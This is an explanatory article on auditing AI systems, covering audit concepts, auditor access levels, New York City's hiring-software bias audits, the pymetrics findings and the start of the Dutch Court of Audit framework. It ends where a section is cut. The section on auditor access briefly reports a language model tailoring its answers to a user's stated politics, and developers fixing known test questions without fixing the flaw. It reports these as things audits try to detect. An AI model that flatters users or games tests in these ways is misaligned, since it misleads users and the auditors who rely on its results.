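# Auditing AI systems for transparency and compliance with ethical standards

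## What an AI audit checks, and what it needs to see

In an AI audit, an independent auditor collects evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reports whether it meets stated criteria. Some companies commission audits to reassure customers, insurers or investors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lays down how auditors must carry them out.

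Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from financial accounting and quality management. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and using it to judge how far the auditee, the organisation under examination, fulfils the criteria.

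Suppose a bank lets software decide loan applications and states that a person reviews every automated refusal. An audit of that statement has five parts. The subject is the review procedure, and the audit's scope, as ISO calls it, sets which branches, kinds of loan and months are covered. The criterion is that a person has reviewed each refusal. The evidence might include the bank's policy document, its log of reviews and the refused applications. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement, based on the findings on each criterion. The recipient might be the bank's board, a regulator or a consumer group, and usually has to rely on the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

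### Evaluations, certificates, inspections and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification, although people often use "audit" for any test of an AI system. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or of the organisation operating it. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both, and its purpose is to give assurance, meaning justified confidence, that the stated information is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard.

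A test result becomes audit evidence when someone compares it with a criterion. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier whose developer claims that it tolerates a certain amount of noise. A tester adds that noise to a set of images and measures whether the classifier keeps the required accuracy. The auditor then judges whether the measurement, logs, monitoring data and development records together support the claim.

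An audit may produce a certificate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) puts certification last of five steps, after scoping, document submission, evidence verification and publication of a report. The certificate states only the outcome, so readers who want the reasons need the report. An official inspector, unlike a commissioned auditor, acts for the state and needs no invitation. The distinction is not strict, however, since ISO groups statutory and regulatory audits with those of independent certification firms, and Lam and colleagues count US food and drug inspections among the models for external AI audits.

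Auditors also differ in their relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself, through its own staff or someone acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party examines it, as when the bank audits the firm that sold it the lending software. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certification firm or a public authority examines it. Internal auditors tend to see the most and convince outsiders the least, partly because their results are rarely shared outside the organisation, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*.

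Sources define a third-party auditor differently. ISO's scheme includes an audit firm that the auditee hires. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call such a firm "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors the auditee does not hire, such as journalists. Whichever label is used, readers of an audit report should know who paid for it, because an auditor that depends on its client for fees has a reason to be lenient.

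### Checking a control and testing an outcome

The bank's human review is a control, which is a measure that an organisation says it has in place to prevent or catch a failure. In a control check, the auditor tests whether the measure is suitable and whether staff carried it out over the period in question. Financial auditors have a developed method for this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets it out in a standard on internal controls over accounting. Applying the method to AI is an analogy, but a fairly close one, since reviewing a loan refusal is similar to countersigning a payment.

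The PCAOB's *AS 2201* divides the check into two steps. The auditor first tests the control's design by determining whether it would achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. The auditor then tests its operation by determining whether people carry it out that way and have the necessary competence and authority. The standard also ranks four methods of testing by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily yield. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never sufficient on its own.

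An auditor can learn from the bank's policy document how the review is designed, including whether the reviewer sees the whole application or only the software's score, whether the review happens before the refusal letter goes out, and whether a junior employee may overturn the software. A reviewer without that power is a poor control, however diligent. The document proves that the bank adopted a rule but is no evidence that anyone followed it.

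The review log is evidence about operation. Suppose the software refused 10,000 applications last year and the log holds 9,940 entries. Sixty refusals then have no recorded review, and the bank's statement that every refusal is reviewed is false unless other records show that those reviews took place. (The PCAOB does not require a control to work without deviation, so a bank that had promised only an effective review might still pass.) The log may also contain signs of haste, such as one employee closing forty cases in three minutes. But even a complete log proves only that someone recorded 10,000 reviews, not that the reviewers read the files.

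The strongest of the three pieces of evidence comes from re-examining refused cases. The auditor draws, say, 200 refusals and gives experienced loan officers the same files that the bank's reviewers had, without the earlier decisions. If the officers would overturn thirty of the refusals and the bank's reviewers overturned two, the reviews took place but caught very little. The re-examination covers only a sample of the records, depends on the judgement of the second group of officers, and leaves out the applications that the software approved.

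An outcome test measures what the system does. The auditor might compare refusal rates between men and women, or submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Good outcomes do not make up for a missing control, however. Under the PCAOB standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get through and on how large the error could be, even if none has happened yet. A bank that skipped its reviews during a year of sound decisions would have no protection if a software update introduced a fault. Reviewers can also follow an excellent procedure and still confirm discriminatory refusals if they share the software's biases.

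It also matters who runs the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditee tests it and the auditor examines the quality of that work. They prefer verification because it costs less and because auditors can judge someone else's tests more critically than their own. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. They work with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest. Verification seems the weaker choice when the auditee has something to hide, because the auditee decides what to test.

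### What the auditor may see

All of this assumes that the bank opens its files. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that how much an auditor can conclude depends on access. As far as was publicly known, outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, which lets the auditor send queries to the system and read the answers, but do little more. The paper contrasts this with grey-box access to some of the model's internal information, white-box access to all of it, and what it calls outside-the-box access, to data, documents and other information about how the system was developed and is used.

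| Access level | What the auditor can use | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Queries of the auditor's choice and the system's answers | That a failure exists; how often it occurs on the test cases | Rare failures, hidden behaviour, causes |
| Model internals (grey- or white-box) | Some or all of the probabilities, activations, gradients and weights; with full access, further training | Whether the model encodes a given attribute; whether stronger attacks or retraining bring out hidden abilities | How staff use the model; why the developer built it that way |
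| Data, documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, interviews | Whether people followed a procedure; where a fault came from | What the system does with inputs nobody has tried |

An AI system accepts more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. If an auditor runs 300 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. For a system that handles a million cases a year, that rate would mean about 10,000 failures. The calculation also holds only if real cases resemble the test cases, and an attacker will deliberately choose cases that do not.

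Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. They use flattery as an example of a problem that access to a model's internals can help auditors test for. A language model may shift its answers to suit a user who has mentioned being conservative or liberal. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which this does not happen, but one with access to the internals can also try to train a classifier to identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers in this way. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a failure to find something may reflect a poor method.

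A higher level of access does not help an auditor check every claim. Complete access to the weights of the bank's model would not show whether people review refusals, since that claim concerns staff and records. The bank may not have the weights anyway. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a deployer, a firm that uses a model built by someone else, as usually holding logs, prompts and records of what the system did, but neither the weights nor the training data. (The paper calls this "grey-box" access, a different sense of the term from Casper's.) To examine anything beyond those materials, the bank's auditor needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

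Later work has mostly accepted the limits of black-box testing and argued about how much they matter. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They see several advantages in it: the evidence clearly comes from the system itself, the same test works on differently built models, developers need not reveal trade secrets, and the low cost allows frequent repetition. They accept that it cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but they think auditors often don't need full access to the development process. The two positions are closer than they look, because they suit different claims. Well-chosen queries may be enough to estimate whether lending software refuses one group more often than another, but they are not enough to support the claim that a model has no concealed dangerous ability.

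*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) refines the scheme. It separates access to the model from information about it and from the time available, and combines these into three levels, from queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. It matches the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Time is a practical bottleneck, as when two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper draws on existing literature and expert discussions, and reports no new experiment on how much more an auditor finds at each level.

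Developers' main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can let an outsider infer parts of its architecture. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces through which auditors can run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. In principle, these measures answer much of the objection, although building interfaces that are both flexible and secure remains a research problem. In practice, Charnock and colleagues find some improvement, such as letting evaluators read a model's written reasoning, but still describe access as inconsistent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers often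 work with outputs alone.

### Public disclosure and confidential access

Giving an auditor access under a duty of confidentiality is different from being transparent to the public. A bank could publish its review policy and let nobody see the log, or it could publish nothing and open every file to an auditor. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) present finance as the model for confidential access, because financial auditors see a company's internal records without making them public.

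What a company publishes about itself does not by itself show compliance, because someone still has to verify it. The company also chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets an outsider know the exact conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. A company can also be open about breaking a rule. For example, a bank that reports reviewing only half of its refusals is transparent but fails the criterion. Some details, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, should perhaps stay secret.

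If the evidence and the method are both confidential, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Lam and colleagues therefore want every audit report to disclose the criteria, the result for each one and the auditor's opinion, while protecting trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to everyone else.

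Neither route works if the evidence does not exist. A system is auditable if its features and records make an independent assessment possible. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. The bank's system is auditable if, for each refusal, the bank keeps the application as the reviewer saw it, the software version, the reviewer's name and the decision. If the bank deletes the applications after a month, later auditors cannot re-examine them, whatever access it offers. Verma and colleagues say developers often regard such record-keeping as slow and optional.

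### From a principle to a criterion

Ethical standards usually begin as principles, such as fairness, that auditors cannot check directly. Lam and colleagues require criteria to be verifiable or observable conditions, clear enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. To turn fairness into such a criterion, the bank might first require that its lending not disadvantage either of two groups. It then needs a measure, such as the impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the highest approval rate of any group. Finally, it needs a threshold, such as 0.8.

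Each of these steps involves value judgements, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay it. If the software approves exactly those people, the approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent. The ratio is 0.67, so the software fails. It passes if the measure is instead the share of creditworthy applicants approved, which is 100 per cent in both groups. Further testing cannot settle which measure to use. Comparing approval rates fits the view that groups should have similar access to credit, perhaps because past disadvantage explains why fewer people in group B could repay, while comparing approvals among creditworthy applicants fits the view that people with the same ability to repay should receive the same treatment.

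Auditors must also judge how to handle uncertainty. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies, and abandons it only if the evidence against it crosses a threshold. Lowering that threshold catches more faulty systems but also fails more compliant ones. The starting presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. Both choices are familiar in law, and statisticians have no special authority to make them.

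The finished criteria take one of four common forms:

- **Legal thresholds** are conditions that a statute or regulation fixes, such as a deadline by which a lender must offer human review.
- **Control lists** name the measures an organisation must have in place. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, contains one.
- **Disclosure lists** name the facts a company should publish, and an assessor counts how many it has published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI developers in this way.
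- **Scored tests** put a fixed set of tasks to the system and grade the answers. For the bank this could be a thousand past applications with known repayment histories.

Passing one of these is little evidence of passing the others. The bank could have every control on the list and still score badly on the thousand applications, or it could publish its approval rates in full even though those rates are illegal.

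This leaves room for audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety- or ethics-washing" and argue that a poor audit can do more harm than none, because it raises trust on false grounds and discourages closer scrutiny. The bank could hire an independent firm to read only the policy document, then advertise an "independently audited" human review without saying anything false. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, so that a reader of the bank's advertisement could find out that nobody had opened the log.

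## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to enforce mandatory bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants or to choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must calculate how often the software favours each group, and the employer must publish the figures. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish very unequal results and still comply.

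### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies if employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement. This includes early screening, so an employer cannot avoid an audit by leaving the final choice to a manager. Junk-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets are exempt.

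The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly. *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, limits the term to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, an employer needs an audit if a software score makes up 40 per cent of a hiring decision and two interviews make up 30 per cent each. If the employer lowers the score's share to 30 per cent and raises each interview's to 35, it no longer needs one, although the same software may still reject many of the same people.

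*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that an applicant can encounter the same vendor's product at two companies but be protected by an audit at only one of them. The applicant can't find out why, because each company decides internally how much weight to give the product's output.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it within the previous year. Before using it, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must allow candidates to request an alternative selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it,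 for example because of a disability.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year for unlawful use, at $1,500 a day. They add that the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting.

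These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease their software from a vendor. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, although the company that wants the audit hires the auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

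### How auditors calculate the ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. If 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job and the tool puts forward 400 men and 150 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Black men.

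The auditor can do all of this with a spreadsheet of each applicant's sex, race and result, without access to the software. This is less than outputs-only access, since the auditor cannot submit test cases, and it gives no way to find out why the rates differ.

In a small group, one selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In the city's own worked example, 17 Native American women apply and the tool selects seven, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided the summary justifies the omission and still gives the number of applicants and their selection rate. The city's example also excludes 250 people whose sex or race the employers did not know. Auditors may not infer missing data, for instance by guessing race from names, so when many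 applicants decline to answer, the ratios describe only those who answered.

Some tools give everyone a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The city calls this share the scoring rate, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. In an example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 64.2 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 37.5 per cent of White applicants score above the median, so the ratio for White applicants is 0.58.

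The median is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 160 men and 40 women, then 16 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. The minimum calculation for scored tools would not reveal this difference. A ratio calculated at the employer's real cut-off would, but the employer might not have set a cut-off when the auditor did the work, or might use a different one for each job.

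### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 does not give job applicants a standard for judging whether a tool's impact ratio of, for example, 0.75 is bad. According to the department, the law does not require employers to take any particular action based on the audit results, although they must still obey federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws.

Most readers borrow a threshold from federal practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination, and courts and agencies have applied it to procedures that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Lawyers call this adverse or disparate impact. In 1978 federal agencies published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The tool with a ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold.

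The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. The ratio also does not account for sample size. If a small firm selects 8 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women, its ratio is 0.75, but selecting two more women would have reversed the gap.

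For this reason, investigators also ask whether the difference is statistically significant. The usual method is a two-sample z-test. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate of both groups together. Then

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary by chance if the two groups had the same underlying rate. A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant at the 5 per cent level. For the 1,000 men and 500 women, *p* is 550/1,500, or 0.367, and z is about 3.8, so chance is a poor explanation. For the small firm, z is about 0.5. The city's tables would show 0.75 in both cases, because the department has set no requirement for statistical significance.

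The federal government may soon abandon the guidelines. In 2026 the Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, of violating civil rights law by issuing guidelines that in effect pressured employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* (2026). In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Final action was projected for November 2026, and the change was projected to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary.

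Dropping the 0.8 mark would not change the city's calculations, but it would make the published ratios harder to interpret. A second proposal, made in July (EEOC, 2026), would abolish the EEO-1 report, the form on which larger employers state the demographics of their workforce. Local Law 144 takes its categories of sex, race and ethnicity from that form, so the city would probably have to write its own list if the form were abolished.

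### What employers published

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The study could not establish whether the employers without reports were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of software, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere the students did not find it. It might also have obtained an audit, disliked the result and broken the law by not publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a breach, because employers may send notices by email or post. Wright and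 colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have shown compliance, but not those in breach, because they don't know which employers the law covers.

Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence that hiring software in New York is fair, because the sample is self-selected. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason not to publish it, since the figure could lead to a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines. It can also reconsider whether the law applies to its tool. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that vendors deliberately build their tools to stay above 0.8, in which case some of the high ratios reflect real effort. It isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations using only eighteen reports.

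Wright and colleagues describe the law as based on a theory of informed choice, in which applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would improve their tools to attract applicants. Applicants had little to compare, however, because there were so few reports, and each was on the employer's own website rather than in a central register. The study also found that the existing reports were hard for ordinary job seekers to access and use.

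### How the city enforced the law

The department relied largely on complaints, which applicants are badly placed to make because they rarely know whether an employer used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the department when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to published accounts of the audit, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found 17 potential problems at the same companies.

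The state auditors checked the enforcer's work by the strongest method, which was to redo its reviews. The gap between 1 and 17 is large enough to discredit the original reviews, even if some of the 17 turn out to be lawful. Some may well be, since the state auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling which tools the law covers.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Since the audit, the department has also gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over at about the start of 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by November he had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The law firm's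 briefing lists algorithmic decision-making as one of his priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Levine's stated strategy is to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. More staff could improve the reviews that the Comptroller criticised, but they could not by themselves set a pass mark for the audits or settle which tools the law covers.

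### The pymetrics models

Better enforcement would produce more audit reports, but their value depends on whether the required calculation detects bias. The best evidence on this comes from pymetrics, which sold hiring software based on computer games.

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics by default recommends those who score above 0.5. Human recruiters are unlikely to consider the rest, since a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average.

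In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics that the company had funded. They inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Two of Wilson's co-authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also co-wrote pymetrics's own analysis of its selection rates, published in 2023. That analysis found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

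Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained far more data for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, with records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their contract, pymetrics could read the paper for 30 days before publication and ask them to remove confidential information, but it could not change or block their findings. The results test the method in Local Law 144 but don't measure compliance with it, because the period ended before New York began enforcing the law and many of the applicants lived in other countries.

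With all the positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.525/0.583, or 0.90. This agrees with the company's own analysis and would look reassuring in a New York audit summary.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 per cent) met both conditions.

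Some of these could be flukes, since hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. It compares the p-value at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k* divided by the number of tests, finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts every result up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to at most 5 per cent. After the correction, 82 positions remained, or 10.6 per cent, of which about four might be false alarms.

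The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about 26 per cent of that group's total. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

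The 2021 audit and the 2026 study are consistent. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that a control was present in seven models, while Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for real applicants. A model that treats groups evenly on training data can still treat them unevenly if the applicants differ from the people in that data. Seven models are also a small sample. If 10.6% of positions show adverse impact, seven chosen at random would include no such case about 46% of the time (0.894^7 ≈ 0.46).

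### Pooled and per-position ratios

An invented example with two jobs shows how a disparity disappears when an auditor adds the positions together.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 1.00 |

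In job A, the tool selects Black applicants at little more than half the rate of White applicants, a difference with a z-score of about 3.8. In job B, it slightly favours Black applicants. Five times as many Black applicants apply for job B as for job A, so the pooled ratio hides the disparity in job A and shows no disparity overall.

Pooling can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an employer selects 80 per cent of applicants from every group for one job and 20 per cent from every group for another. If most White applicants go for the first job and most Black applicants for the second, the pooled ratio will be very low, even though the employer treats the groups equally for each job. The employer could then face suspicion over a gap that comes entirely from which jobs people applied for.

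Bommasani and colleagues also report an impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which is easy to confuse with the 0.90. The 0.90 compares two selection rates after pooling all the applications, while the 0.839 is an average of the ratios within each position. The figure for White applicants reflects this difference. They had the highest selection rate overall, so their pooled ratio would be exactly 1, but their average is 0.962 because another group did better in some positions. The paper calls the figure a microaverage but doesn't give the weights, so readers cannot reproduce it from the published table. Averaging also hides the problem, since 0.839 is still above 0.8.

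New York's rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers. In the rules' worked example, a vendor collects the data and gives them to an auditor, who combines them. The department's guidance says that the employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of job. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that this may conflict with the city's guidance. They point out that federal guidelines were written to detect discrimination by a single employer and are already applied job by job.

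Pooling is useful because many positions attract too few applicants from a minority group for a reliable test, and per-position testing would miss bias in those jobs. A small employer might also have no usable audit without other companies' data. These are reasons to publish the pooled figure alongside the per-position results, with the number of applicants for each, but not to publish it alone. The vendor already holds the records needed for both.

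The pymetrics findings also have limits. About 62 per cent of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to underestimate the number of affected positions. They don't know how each employer used the recommendations. Other vendors' products, such as software that reads CVs, may behave differently. The study also did not establish that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not determine whether the needs of the job justified the models or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

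### What the calculation leaves out

Even a per-position audit would cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and not age or disability, which other laws protect. Wright and colleagues mention an age-discrimination case that the EEOC settled in 2023, in which an employer's software automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit of that software could have reported excellent ratios for every required category.

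The audits also don't test whether the software picks people who can do the job. In the department's collected *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a commenter objected that the draft rules equated bias with differences in scores between groups and ignored whether the scores were valid. The objection has some merit, because a lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group but would be useless for choosing staff. A gap in selection rates might reflect a real difference in relevant experience, or it could come from a test that penalises one group while measuring nothing relevant. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of how the selected people perform at work, which Bommasani and colleagues also lacked.

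Another harm, repeated rejection of the same person, is visible only when applications are tracked across employers. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, only about 3 per cent of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected every time, although this group had only 522 people. Using a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications.

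They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including job types and countries, so the comparison does not prove that a shared vendor is the cause. But it is clear how a shared vendor could cause repeated rejections. Pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for each new application, and in 42 cases different companies used the same model, so someone who applies to two of those companies gets the same score from both.

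To find out whether such applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers ran the records of 939 people through 495 models. Each person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only for positions connected to their earlier choices. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An auditor who follows New York's rules would not notice this, because the rules require counts of selections within groups, and those counts can be the same whether the software rejects different people each time or the same people everywhere.

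## Dutch welfare algorithms: ethical safeguards followed, bias still found

New York's bias audits report outcome figures and do not cover how employers manage their software. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, instead examined the controls around nine government algorithms. It ran no bias tests of its own and concluded that six of the nine fell short. A year later Amsterdam tried out a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city had relied on the Court's framework and tested the model for bias, but the model still treated groups unequally on live applications.

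### The Court of Audit's framework and findings

The Court wrote its framework in 2021, when the Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms. The Court's full report on the nine algorithms, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), lists risks under four themes and pairs each with a question for the auditor.

| Theme | Example of a question | What the auditors found |
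|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the organisation recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? | Both organisations that had outsourced their algorithm lacked such controls |
| Model and data | Does the organisation make sure that its modelling choices create no bias? | Most organisations did not check for bias |
| Privacy | Has the organisation assessed the effects on data protection, where the law requires it? | Seven of nine had done so |
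| IT management | Are access rights to the algorithm's environment up to date? | Six could not tell whether only the right staff had access |

The Court covers ethics, a fifth perspective, by linking four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability with transparency) to questions under the other themes. Ethics has no questions of its own. The Court links fairness, for example, to the questions about bias in the model, bias in the data, and whether the people affected took part in development.

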